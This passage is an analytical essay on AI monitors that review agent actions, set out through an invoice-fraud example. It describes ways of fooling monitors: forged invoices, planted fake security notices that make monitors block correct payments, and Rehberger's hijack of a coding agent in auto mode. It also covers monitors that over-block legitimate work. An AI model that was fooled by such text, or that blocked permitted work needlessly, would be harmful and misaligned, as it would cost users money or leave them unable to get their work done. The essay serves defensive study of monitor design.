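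### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI's figures look better than Trajectory's. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, which involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data to an outside address. When they included other harms, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed the remaining cases mostly because it rated the harm as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

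OpenAI's 99.3% figure doesn't predict the results of Trajectory's later test. If Auto-review had stopped 99.3% of the 137 attacks that worked on an unprotected GPT-5.6 Sol, about 1 would have succeeded instead of 42. Trajectory used different attacks, and OpenAI may have changed the reviewing model in between. OpenAI also counted only cases that the reviewer judged, but a lone user needs to know how often the whole system fails, including when the reviewer never sees the action.

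Human and automated testers were sometimes able to mislead OpenAI's Auto-review into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI is working to fix these cases, but they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

### A later attack on auto mode

About three weeks after Anthropic published the Trajectory results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, asking the agent to summarise a web page could end with it running an attacker's code. Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and each succeeded in three or four of its runs. With only five runs, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. But one repeatable attack shows that zero successes in 720 attempts didn't mean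 auto mode was secure.

The two results are compatible because the attacks were different. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed a planted instruction. The attacker instead arranged the agent's environment so that reasonable-looking steps had a harmful result. A screen for hostile instructions had none to find, and withholding text from the monitor couldn't help because the commands themselves looked harmless.

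In a few runs, the agent noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Shutting down a running program can look destructive, and the evidence that the program was malicious may have been in text withheld from the classifier. If so, withholding that text led the monitor to block the repair.

Rehberger says Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, it is a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". He and Willison both recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and without the user's passwords. That is good advice for programming, but it doesn't help much with the designer's invoices, because her agent needs access to her bank account to pay them. A sandbox that permits payments can't check whether the account being paid belongs to the printer.

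### How a second person compares

A second person is vulnerable to only some of these attacks. White type on an invoice doesn't affect a colleague because she can't see it. But a well-written email from the printer's real mailbox could deceive her as easily as the designer, and could also deceive the agent and monitor if they rely on it.

But the colleague can telephone the printer on a number she already has. The thief, who controls the mailbox and the invoice, would then also have to control the phone line or deceive whoever answers. None of the three monitors makes such a call. OpenAI's reviewer occasionally makes read-only checks, but these help only if they find a record that the thief couldn't alter.

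Attackers can also practise against a monitor, because anyone can subscribe to the same service. They can try different texts until one works, then use it on other customers. A thief can't practise on the designer's colleague this way, and repeated failed attempts would probably make her suspicious. But the provider can fix a weakness for all its customers at once. Parker says Chrome's automatic updates deliver such fixes very quickly, whereas a colleague who has learned to recognise a fraud protects only her own office.

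## What should the monitor check that the agent does not control?

A monitor needs a separate source to check the invoice against, as a colleague has when they phone the printer. If three AI models from different companies check a payment only against the same forged invoice, each will find that it matches, and the designer will have three approvals that all depend on one email.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It considers the smallest number of separate faults, such as a forged document or an out-of-date database, that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of the five read the same database, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers can't raise that number while three approvals still suffice, because the original three still read the same database.

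If an action needs two approvals from three copies of one model, and each copy reads a different record, an attacker has to corrupt two records. A flaw in the model itself could still affect all three copies. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations but do not test it on real models.

### Twelve monitors and three records

Luca Zanolini, an independent researcher, ran tests of this kind for *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, an October 2026 preprint. In the simulated task, an agent proposes to pay a fictional supplier. The user's request names the supplier but not the account or the amount, so a monitor has to check both against an independent record, called a source. The three sources were the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal.

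Zanolini built twelve monitors by pairing each of four small models, made by Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, with each of the three sources. Every monitor received the request, the proposed payment, the agent's note justifying the payment, and one source.

Some attacks changed a single source, by swapping in false payment details or planting a note, so only the four monitors that read that source were exposed to the change. Others put a persuasive note in the agent's justification, which all twelve monitors read. The attacker wanted to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

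Zanolini set the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before querying any model. A pilot study contradicted the original theory, which assumed that the same groups of monitors would fail in both directions. Zanolini revised the theory and tested it on new payments and attacks, collecting 111,752 verdicts. The small-model results below come from this second study.

### What fooled the monitors

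When an attack got a fraud approved, it fooled the monitors that read the forged record, regardless of which company had built their model. Monitors that read the other two records still refused. This pattern held in 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud tests.

Part of the result follows from the design, since a forged invoice can't affect a monitor that never sees it. The more informative finding is that forgeries fooled monitors from all four model families, while the agent's justification hardly ever got a fraud approved, even though it could have fooled every monitor at once. An attacking model rewrote the justifications over 60 rounds, usually guided by how close the monitor came to approving. The most successful justifications won approval for only 8.3% of the frauds used to develop them.

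Stronger models were no better at detecting a forged record. Zanolini replayed 340 of the pilot's tests on several leading models, without pre-registering this part. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave the wrong verdict whenever someone had substituted false details in the source they read, and the right verdict otherwise. However capable a monitor is, it can't determine the true account number from a forged invoice alone.

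The notes meant to block correct payments were typically fake security notices saying that the supplier was under investigation. All 38 made Mistral's model reject at least half of the correct payments across its three monitors combined. Only 17 did so for Alibaba's model, 9 for Meta's and none for Google's, which was the smallest of the four models.

DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model that Zanolini groups with the leading models, rejected 45% of correct payments when the justification contained notes written for the small models. In the replayed tests, Opus 5.5 and Astra ignored every planted note, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon obeyed one. The results depended on how well a model ignored instructions planted in its data, which its size didn't predict. Zanolini also had DeepSeek write notes aimed at Opus, but none changed any of 640 verdicts. That attempt cost only about $76, so a better-funded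 attacker might succeed.

Opus had a different weakness, which Zanolini found by accident. It refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice email contained a stray line that looked like a sign of tampering, even though the line gave no instruction and all the payment details matched.

### Counting sources instead of votes

A simple vote among the twelve monitors can't stop both kinds of attack. A forged record can get the four monitors that read it to approve, so a safe vote must require at least five approvals. But the most effective blocking notes made eight to ten monitors refuse. That left at most four approvals, so a five-approval vote would block a correct payment.

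Zanolini proposes counting sources instead of approvals. A payment goes ahead only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two sources between them. Four approvals are not enough if all four monitors read only the invoice, but two are enough if one monitor read the invoice and the other read the accounting record.

| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
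| Best vote, weighted by each monitor's accuracy | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Any 5 of the 12 | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 57.1% | 0% |
| All 12 | 99.3% | 0% |

The 0.9% is not comparable with auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% on ordinary work, because most of the correct payments in this test were targeted by a blocking attack. The 95% intervals run from 0.3% to 1.8% for the two-source rule and from 3.7% to 11.2% for the best vote. The 6.5-percentage-point advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when Zanolini tuned the rules without any of the attacks aimed at one of the model families.

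The two-source rule needs only two approvals, so a forged record and one stray mistake can together let a fraud through. This accounts for the 0.1%. Requiring two approvals from outside any one source removed these cases but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The note that broke the rule

The two-source rule works only if, whatever note an attacker plants, the monitors that still approve have read at least two sources. The general condition is:

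A ∪ R ≠ M

Here M is the full set of monitors, A is any set that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R is any set that one attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. If some A and R together include every monitor, then every monitor outside R is in A. When only the monitors outside R approve, the payment could be a correct one under a blocking attack or a fraud with a forged record. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so no rule can treat them differently.

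In the second study, one note broke this condition by making ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments. The two that still approved both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make them approve a fraud. Zanolini had committed in advance to treating this outcome as a negative result, and reports that no rule over the twelve AI monitors would withstand every attack in the study.

Adding a rule engine fixed the problem. A rule engine is ordinary software that compares fixed fields, such as an account number and an amount, and can't be persuaded by text. Zanolini had planned a version of the study in which a rule engine checked payments against the accounting record. Under the note that broke the original group, two readers of the invoice and the rule engine now approved the payment. Their approvals covered two sources, so the payment went ahead. With the rule engine, the condition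 held against all the measured attacks, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

A forged accounting record would still fool the rule engine. Adding a rule engine to a majority vote would achieve little, because the persuaded monitors could outvote it. Zanolini accepts that if all three sources were tables with the same fields, three rule engines could do this job without AI. AI monitors are useful because they can read an invoice email or a web page, which is necessary before its contents can be compared with a payment.

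### The printer's invoice with three records

If three monitors all read the altered £2,400 invoice from the designer's printing firm, all three approve the payment and the thief gets the money.

Suppose instead that one AI monitor reads the invoice and another reads the account details on the printer's web portal. A rule engine compares the account number with the payee record the designer saved at her bank when she first paid the printer. The payment needs approvals based on two sources.

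| What has happened | Invoice | Portal | Saved payee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month, old account | Approves | Approves | Approves | Paid |
| Thief altered the invoice | Approves | Blocks | Blocks | Blocked |
| Printer really changed banks | Approves | Approves | Blocks | Paid |
| Thief altered the invoice and portal | Approves | Approves | Blocks | Thief paid |
| Old account, but notes persuade both AI monitors to refuse | Blocks | Blocks | Approves | Blocked |

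The rule stops the original fraud, but it gives the same verdict for a real change of bank as it does when a thief controls both the invoice and the portal. A thief who has broken into the printer's mailbox may easily get into the portal too, by requesting a password reset and opening the emailed link.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, provide a way to count sources that accounts for this. For each record i, let D(i) be the set of places where a single break-in would be enough to corrupt that record. The number of independent sources is then:

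m = the size of the smallest set X that shares at least one member with every D(i)

m is the smallest number of break-ins that could corrupt all the records. For the invoice, D contains the printer's mailbox. For the portal, D contains the printer's mailbox and the portal's own systems. For the saved payee, D contains the designer's bank login. A single break-in at the printer's mailbox can corrupt both the invoice and the portal, so m is 1 for that pair and they should count as one source. For the invoice and the saved payee, m is 2.

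If the designer's system counts sources this way, it blocks any payment that doesn't match the saved payee, so the thief who altered the portal gets nothing. If the printer really has changed banks, the system also blocks the payment until she telephones the printer and updates the saved payee herself, as the colleague in the finance department would have done.

The last row of the table shows the same weakness that Zanolini found with twelve monitors. When notes lead both AI monitors to refuse, only the rule engine still approves, and its approval alone can't be enough because someone might have changed the saved payee. Zanolini shows that a group of one AI monitor and two rule engines, each reading a different record, can survive any one such attack. The designer may not need this, since she can resolve a wrongly blocked invoice with a phone call, while a wrongly approved one costs her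 £2,400.

### Why not give one monitor all the records?

A provider might prefer a single monitor that reads the invoice, the portal and the saved payee together. Pandey and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with an agent. They gave five models five documents about each payment and planted a malicious instruction in one document. When the agent read all five documents together, four of the models sent the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks, while the fifth, Claude Opus 4.8, never did.

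Pandey and colleagues then had the same model read each document separately, so the planted instruction could affect only one of the five readings. Ordinary software compared the results and accepted a value only if at least four documents supported it. No wrong payment went through with any model. Each model faced only 54 attacks, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

One model read all the documents in each run, so the protection came from keeping the documents apart, not from using models made by different companies. The model still had to read the honest documents correctly. If it misread the same kind of account number in all five, the mistake would pass the comparison.

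### Which records a lone user has

The designer has no accounting department, but she does have several records that a thief in the printer's mailbox can't change:

- Her bank stores the payees she has saved and the payments she has made. Both contain fixed fields that a rule engine can compare. They sit behind one login, so they count as one source against someone who has her password.
- Her mailbox contains earlier invoices with the old account number. A thief in the printer's mailbox can't alter emails that have already arrived in hers.
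- Her order, or the quote she accepted, shows roughly what the printer should charge. It can confirm the amount but not the account.
- Her phone contains the printer's number from before the fraud, so she can call and ask.

Some banks also check whether an account belongs to the named payee. Pandey and colleagues require both this check and a list of approved accounts, because in their tests a thief could pass the name check by using an account with a matching name.

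These records help only with suppliers she has paid before. When a new supplier emails a first invoice, that email may be the only record of the account number. Pandey and colleagues prove that if an attacker could have altered the only record, no rule can safely approve the payment without a trusted record from elsewhere. The designer would have to get the supplier's phone number from a source other than the email and call to confirm the account number.

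Corroboration is also rarer than it appears. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 software packages and found that 16% seemed to have three independent records of where the code came from. But two of those records depended on GitHub, the site that hosted the code, so none actually had three. They also examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists and found that about three-quarters of the entries relied on a single authority.

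An agent can create false corroboration by copying. Suppose it reads the thief's account number in the invoice and saves it in the designer's contacts. A monitor that compares a payment with the contacts will find a match, but both account numbers come from the same email. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict test that treats two pieces of evidence as independent only if their original sources don't overlap.

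The designer should keep some records that the agent cannot change. If the agent can add payees at her bank, a planted instruction could make it save a thief's account as a payee and then propose a payment that matches. She would do better to add or change payees herself and let the agent prepare the payments.

The monitor also has to obtain the record without relying on the agent's copy. Two designs for checking whether an agent has finished a computer task do this. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the checking model chooses what to inspect and can look directly at the state of the machine. The surrounding software, rather than the agent, labels the source of each piece of evidence. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), the checker uses fresh screenshots to confirm that the intended change happened and that protected fields have kept their values. Both check an action after the agent has taken it, which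 is too late for a bank transfer, but a monitor could collect evidence in the same way beforehand.

Few designs give monitors separate evidence. Zanolini found that published monitors typically see the agent's whole record of actions and results, and that monitors working together usually see the same material. The only exception Zanolini found was the system by Pandey and colleagues.

### The same idea applied to code

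Anthropic has added checks of this kind to auto mode for programming. Before the agent sends code to a shared repository, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work (changes not yet recorded in version control), the classifier receives the version-control software's report of what has changed. The report can show that there is work to lose when the agent has wrongly assumed there is none.

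These facts serve the same purpose as the saved payee because they come from somewhere other than the agent's account of its work. But the classifier still has to interpret them, whereas a rule engine would block a payment if the account number didn't match.

The classifier may also fail to recognize that a repository is public. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it assumes a repository is private unless the name and host suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. When Claude Code sends the request to the classifier, that evidence has to be in the user's messages or the agent's commands, because the classifier doesn't read the commands' output. If the agent queried the hosting site and learned that a repository was public, the classifier would not see the answer.

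The classifier could then mistake a public repository with an ordinary name for a private one and let the agent upload confidential code to it. A user can prevent this by saying in a message that the repository is public. The classifier's rules on passwords and personal data don't depend on whether the repository is private, since Anthropic doesn't treat a private repository as a safe place for either.

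### Where more records would not help

The evidence for counting sources comes mainly from one invented payment task, and the results depended on how the monitors were instructed. At first, Meta's model approved 6 of 20 obvious frauds when checking them against the accounting record. Before the attacks began, Zanolini rewrote the instructions to tell monitors to compare each field, and none of the small models then approved any of the 20. A monitor with less careful instructions might therefore approve frauds even when its source is genuine.

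The two-source rule also works only if attackers cannot persuade monitors to approve a harmful action. In this study they almost never could, but Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text led monitors of coding agents to allow harmful actions. If one note can persuade monitors that read different sources, the number of sources gives no protection. Even without an attack, similar models may misread two genuine records in the same way.

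Many of an agent's actions have no fields to compare with a record. A rule engine can check an account number, but not whether an email to an unhappy client has the right tone or whether a contract clause is wise. No record contains the right answer, and two careful people might disagree. Zanolini expects the results to also apply to refunds, changes of address and requests for access, which can be checked against existing records, but has not tested any of them.

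Records also can't show that the request itself was wrong. If the printer sends the same invoice twice, the second payment will match the invoice, the portal and the saved payee. A payment will also match them if the leaflets never arrived or someone else is using the designer's laptop. Zanolini assumes the request is legitimate and suggests monitors could also read records of intent, such as purchase orders, though this is untested. The designer's purchase order could show that she asked for 500 leaflets for £2,400, but a monitor would need her payment history to detect that she had already paid for them.

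## Whose interests does a reviewer run by the provider serve?

The company that provides a monitor may benefit when a payment goes out faster, while a colleague in the finance department acting as second approver gains nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supply an agent, write the instructions for the monitor that reviews it, and decide which of the monitor's test results to publish.

Fewer interruptions are also part of what these companies sell. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. An agent that runs longer gets more done for its user and uses more of the service the provider sells. The provider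 and the user therefore often both want longer runs, but they may disagree about how much risk to accept for them.

### The self-review threat

The international board that sets ethics standards for accountants calls part of this problem a self-review threat (IESBA, 2025). This is the risk that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate" earlier work when relying on it for a current task. The earlier work may be the accountant's own or that of anyone else in the same firm, so a firm can't remove the threat just by giving the review to a different employee. By the same reasoning, a provider can't remove it by giving the review to a different model.

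The code treats this separately from a self-interest threat, in which a financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgement. An honest accountant with nothing to gain can still be a poor judge of her own accounts, because the assumption that led to a mistake also makes the mistake look correct. A provider faces both threats. Even without a commercial motive, staff who assume that a vague request gives an agent wide permission may train the agent and write the monitor's rules on that assumption.

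The comparison with accounting isn't exact, because the agent prepares the payment on the designer's behalf and one could argue that the provider is checking her work, not its own. The threat is clearer when the provider tests its monitor, because the same company designed the monitor, chose how cautious to make it, and reports how well it works.

IESBA also distinguishes independence of mind, which an accountant has if nothing is compromising her judgement, from independence in appearance, which she has if a reasonable and informed outsider would have no good cause to think her judgement is compromised. Even if every verdict from a provider's monitor were fair, a user would still have good reason to want outside evidence. But the code doesn't disqualify an accountant for every threat to her independence. She has to decide whether the threat is acceptably small and, if it isn't, remove its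 cause, add safeguards or decline the work.

### Approving too much

Commercial pressure could make a monitor too lenient, and it might have influenced several decisions the providers have described. Anthropic's second stage greatly reduced false blocks but let more harmful actions through. Many programmers probably wanted that trade-off, but Anthropic made the choice for everyone, including later users whose agents' mistakes are harder to undo. OpenAI ran its reviewer at a low reasoning setting, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk. They don't say how many more harmful actions a stronger reviewer would catch or what it would cost, so users can't judge whether OpenAI chose well.

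On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses in Claude Code. This removed one reason for users to turn auto mode off. Anthropic now pays for each of those reviews itself, which gives it some reason to keep them few and cheap.

Anthropic has loosened at least one default rule. When auto mode launched, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block, because this can bypass review. By October 2026, Anthropic allowed pushes to any branch of the repository in use, including the main one. The classifier still blocks force-pushes and pushes containing secrets, and it evaluates pushes to branches with names such as "production" separately.

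The configuration guide gives no reason for the new rule, but it lists blocked pushes to a user's own repositories among the most common false blocks. Anthropic may simply have been trying to reduce these errors. A lone programmer loses little, since she has no colleague whose review the agent could bypass. In a team, a direct push could put code on the main branch without the human approval that auto mode's rules require before a merge.

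Anthropic tightened other rules over the same period, for example by adding the hard denial for data theft, but its advice to users became less cautious. At launch, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Less than five months later, it made auto mode the default for ordinary sessions and advised users to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Improvements to the classifier may justify this change, but commercial pressure might also explain it, and the published evidence isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

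### Refusing too much, and who pays for mistakes

If a provider had to pay for every harmful action its monitor approved, it would have a strong reason to refuse doubtful actions. The providers' contracts leave most losses with the user, which removes much of that reason.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features responsible for what the agent does and for any payments it makes for them. Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes reviewing the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

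Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make the user responsible for all of the agent's actions and limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. The archiving service ConductAtlas (2026) captured the terms on 21 October 2026, when they still had the October 2025 date.

Suppose the designer pays $20 a month for her agent, and the monitor approves the £2,400 transfer to the thief. Even if she won a claim, these limits would cap it at $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Neither company's liability clause makes an exception for actions that its own monitor approved. By accepting Anthropic's terms, she also agrees to independently confirm the accuracy of the agent's actions before relying on them, which is the job she wanted the monitor to do. An engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible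 for what happens".

The limits apply only as far as local law allows. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic has separate terms for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or business, so a freelance designer paying a supplier probably wouldn't qualify.

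A colleague who approves a fraudulent payment doesn't normally repay it either, but she has to explain it to an employer who could dismiss her. A provider could take on similar responsibility by promising to cover losses, up to a fixed sum, from actions its monitor approved. It would then have a financial reason to miss fewer fraudulent payments, but also to block more legitimate ones.

The evidence that monitors sometimes block too much points to missing information as the cause, rather than the provider's concern about liability. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and the places where the project's code is already stored. It may therefore block an upload to the user's own cloud storage until she lists that storage as trusted. Anthropic says that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's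 documentation of its reviewer gives the company's own liability as a reason for a block.

Counting denials doesn't show whether a monitor is too strict. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure would be the same if every denial had been a mistake.

### Favouring business partners

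A monitor could also favour some businesses over others. OpenAI has commercial ties to sellers whose goods an agent might buy or recommend. Under its June 2026 merchant terms, OpenAI (2026) accepts product information from merchants for use in its products. Its service terms also mention a payment wallet and tools that let businesses manage their listings in ChatGPT. These ties could give OpenAI a motive to favour some sellers, but they aren't evidence that its reviewer has done so.

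Suppose the designer asks her agent to order 500 leaflets at a good price, and the agent picks one of the provider's partners, which charges £200 more than her usual printer. The monitor would probably approve the order, because she asked for leaflets and the payment looks safe. The four main kinds of harm that OpenAI designed its reviewer to stop don't include a poor choice of supplier. A colleague might ask why she hadn't used her usual printer.

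In this example the bias comes from the agent, and the monitor fails to correct it. The monitor would itself be biased if, for example, it let the agent send customer data to a partner but not to an equally trustworthy rival. Researchers could test for this by showing the monitor pairs of actions that differ only in whether the business is a partner, then comparing approval rates. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published tests include this comparison, so they can't show whether the monitors have this bias.

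### What a provider gains by reviewing well

A provider also has commercial reasons to stop harm. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, would not approve running agents without permission checks because the security and legal risks were too great. One of its engineers had started building his own reviewer, according to Vorwerck, but dropped the project when auto mode became available. A provider whose monitor became known for approving disastrous actions would probably lose customers like Nuro.

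A provider also sees far more cases than any colleague could. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had set a rule allowing all commands to programs such as Python. OpenAI found a similar habit among a sizable minority of its own staff. A lone user may not realise that such a rule is dangerous, but Claude Code's auto mode suspends it for her. When Apollo Research's attacks revealed a weakness in the classifier, Anthropic could improve it for all its customers.

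Reputation is a weaker safeguard when nobody notices the monitor's mistake. If the monitor approves the thief's invoice, the designer may blame the printer's poor security or herself, and the loss of £2,400 is unlikely to make the news. Users might never discover some of the harmful actions a monitor misses. Mistaken blocks are easier to notice, and in the earlier example of 10,000 actions they were also far more common. A provider that relied on complaints would therefore mostly hear that its monitor was too strict.

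### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default both reports safety tests and promotes the product. Anthropic brought in outsiders (Apollo, Trajectory Labs and a research vendor) for much of the evidence and published auto mode's misses as well as its successes.

However, these tests don't fully support Anthropic's claim in the announcement that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Of the results Anthropic published, only the tester study and the comparison of flagged sessions included people approving actions. Apollo's figures compare the classifier before and after Anthropic's changes, and Trajectory's compare agents with and without a monitor, so neither can show whether auto mode is better than a person.

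The main commercial claim is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. People who choose auto mode may already be more productive, or may have work that suits long unattended runs. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their quality.

ICAEW (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, forbids its members to make exaggerated claims or unsubstantiated comparisons with other people's work in their publicity. Software companies don't have to follow that code, but it is a useful standard. The comparison with Codex would probably pass, because an outside company ran it on scenarios withheld from Anthropic, and Anthropic described the method and some of its limits. The claim about "every measure" would be harder to defend.

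Anthropic still paid for the comparison and decided to publish it, and readers can't know whether it would have done so if its own product had lost. All of OpenAI's figures for Auto-review come from its own staff, who also reported that their testers had misled the reviewer. In both cases, users depend on the provider to report bad news about its own product.

### What the provider learns from reviewing

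To judge an action, a monitor may have to read the designer's messages, invoices and bank details. The provider usually has this material already because the agent's model runs on its servers, so using its monitor gives it little new information. According to OpenAI, Codex also stores transcripts of the reviews on the user's computer by default. The designer can use them to check what the reviewer has been approving, but anyone else who gets into her files can read them too.

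Privacy also depends on what the provider does with the material afterwards. OpenAI's terms allow it to train models on users' content unless they opt out. Anthropic's terms are similar, but they also allow it to train on conversations flagged for safety review, even after a user opts out. That clause doesn't specify whether a block by auto mode counts as a flag. In its August study of flagged sessions, Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, a stricter limit than its terms require.

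A chartered accountant works under stricter rules. ICAEW's code requires a firm to get authorisation before using a client's confidential information for training or to develop technology. The code suggests explaining, preferably in writing, what information the firm would use, for what purpose, and whether anyone could be identified from the result. The duty of confidentiality also covers third parties. The printer's bank details are on the designer's invoice, but the printer has no agreement with the AI provider. Under Anthropic's terms, the designer instead guarantees that she has whatever permissions Anthropic needs to process the invoice.

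### Remedies

Publishing the monitor's policy lets outsiders see some of the provider's choices. OpenAI includes Auto-review's default policy in the open-source code for Codex, so anyone can compare versions and would notice a rule that favoured a named partner. Claude Code has a command that prints the classifier's default rules, which would reveal a change like the one for pushes. But a written policy doesn't show how the model applies it, and a provider can replace the model without changing the policy.

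Where users can edit the rules, they can reject some of those choices. A manager at Garner Health, another company in Vorwerck's article, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The designer could likewise add a rule against paying any account she hasn't used before, although the classifier would need a record of the accounts she has used to apply it. Fixed rules have gaps too. Anthropic's sample rule requiring human approval for pushes covers commands that begin with "git push", but it misses the same command written with an option between the two words. Most users will probably never write a rule, so the provider's defaults will apply to them.

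If outsiders test the monitor on data the provider never sees, the provider can't tune the monitor to the test. Apollo and Trajectory both withheld material for this reason. But the provider may still choose the tester, the questions and which results to publish. A stronger arrangement would let the tester publish everything and repeat the test after each major change to the monitor. Users can also check the monitor's decisions in their own work. OpenAI says Codex can export a log of prompts, approval decisions and results, and the designer could compare a sample of approved payments with her own records each month. This would reveal some of the monitor's mistakes, but only after the money had gone.

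Using a reviewer from another company would remove the self-review threat, because that company didn't build the agent. It may not reduce shared mistakes by much, since leading models from different providers often make the same errors, so the main benefit is that the reviewer has different interests. But a company that sells a competing agent might gain by making its rival's agent look dangerous, and the designer would also have to let a second company read her invoices. The reviewer that Nuro's engineer began to build had the further advantage of involving another person. It approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack, a workplace messaging service. A lone user could build the same system, but she could send the sensitive actions only to herself.

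## When may the user overrule the monitor?

Suppose the monitor blocks the £2,400 transfer to the printer's new account. In a finance department, a manager could settle a disagreement between the clerk and the colleague who refused to release the payment. The designer has no manager, so only she can decide whether to override the block and let the transfer go ahead. If she can override every block, the monitor's blocks are only advice, and a thief who has convinced her still gets the money. But if she can never override one, the provider decides what she may do with her own money and files.

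### What users can override today

In Codex, a user who disagrees with Auto-review can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one of them. According to OpenAI, this approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

In Claude Code, the user can lift many blocks by telling the agent what she wants. Anthropic requires her message to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" would not lift a block, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless she says it also covers later ones.

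A user cannot lift a hard denial, such as the one against data theft, by sending a message. But if she wants a blocked data transfer to go ahead, she can leave auto mode or run the command herself, as Anthropic points out. The denial therefore restricts only the agent. She can also change the rules by replacing Auto-review's policy with her own or removing the hard denial from Claude Code's list.

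So neither company can stop a lone user who is willing to do the work by hand. This protects her well if hostile text has hijacked the agent, because the agent can't override the denial and she has no reason to run a strange command herself. It protects her much less if a thief has deceived her, since she can still pay him through her banking app.

### Why the user should have the last word

The money and files belong to the user, and she bears the loss if she overrules the monitor wrongly. The providers' contracts leave most losses with her, which weakens any claim the providers have to the final say.

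She may also have information the monitor doesn't have. If she has just phoned the printer and confirmed the new account, the block is a mistake and only she knows it. Many other blocks will be mistakes too. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 40 of the monitor's 57 blocks stopped acceptable actions.

A further argument is that people abandon reviews that get in their way. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Few of these users had only narrow rules, since 5% of all active users allowed every shell command and the 43% mentioned earlier allowed every command to a program such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with the checks off. At the software company Gusto, prompt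 fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

These users were avoiding permission prompts, which are frequent and mostly concern safe commands. A monitor blocks actions much less often, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people leave auto mode after a block. Some of the rules may also have been sensible choices by people whose machines held nothing they minded losing. The figures are good evidence that users won't put up with constant review, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't accept an occasional firm refusal.

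A user who leaves auto mode to make one refused upload also loses the classifier's review of everything that follows until she switches back. Permission prompts normally replace that review, and most people approve them. Overriding the refusal for that upload alone would preserve more protection.

### Why she should not always have it

A user who has just been blocked usually wants to finish the job, which makes it harder to judge whether the block was right. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people approved about 85% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. If the designer overrode correct blocks at that rate, about 18 of the 20 harmful actions in the earlier example would go ahead, instead of 3. However, the testers saw an ordinary prompt, with no warning that a monitor had objected. A warning should make people more careful, but a user who overrode half of the correct blocks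 would still let about 12 of the 20 through.

The designer's knowledge doesn't help if it comes from the thief. She may feel certain about the new account because she has read a convincing email that the thief sent from the printer's real address. The monitor can't tell from her confidence whether she telephoned the printer or only read the email.

Ownership justifies an override only if the user would bear the harm it might cause. It gives her no right to publish a client's customer list or take down a website that other people use. The provider may also reasonably refuse to let its agent do such things, even if it can't stop her from doing them herself.

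### Four blocked actions

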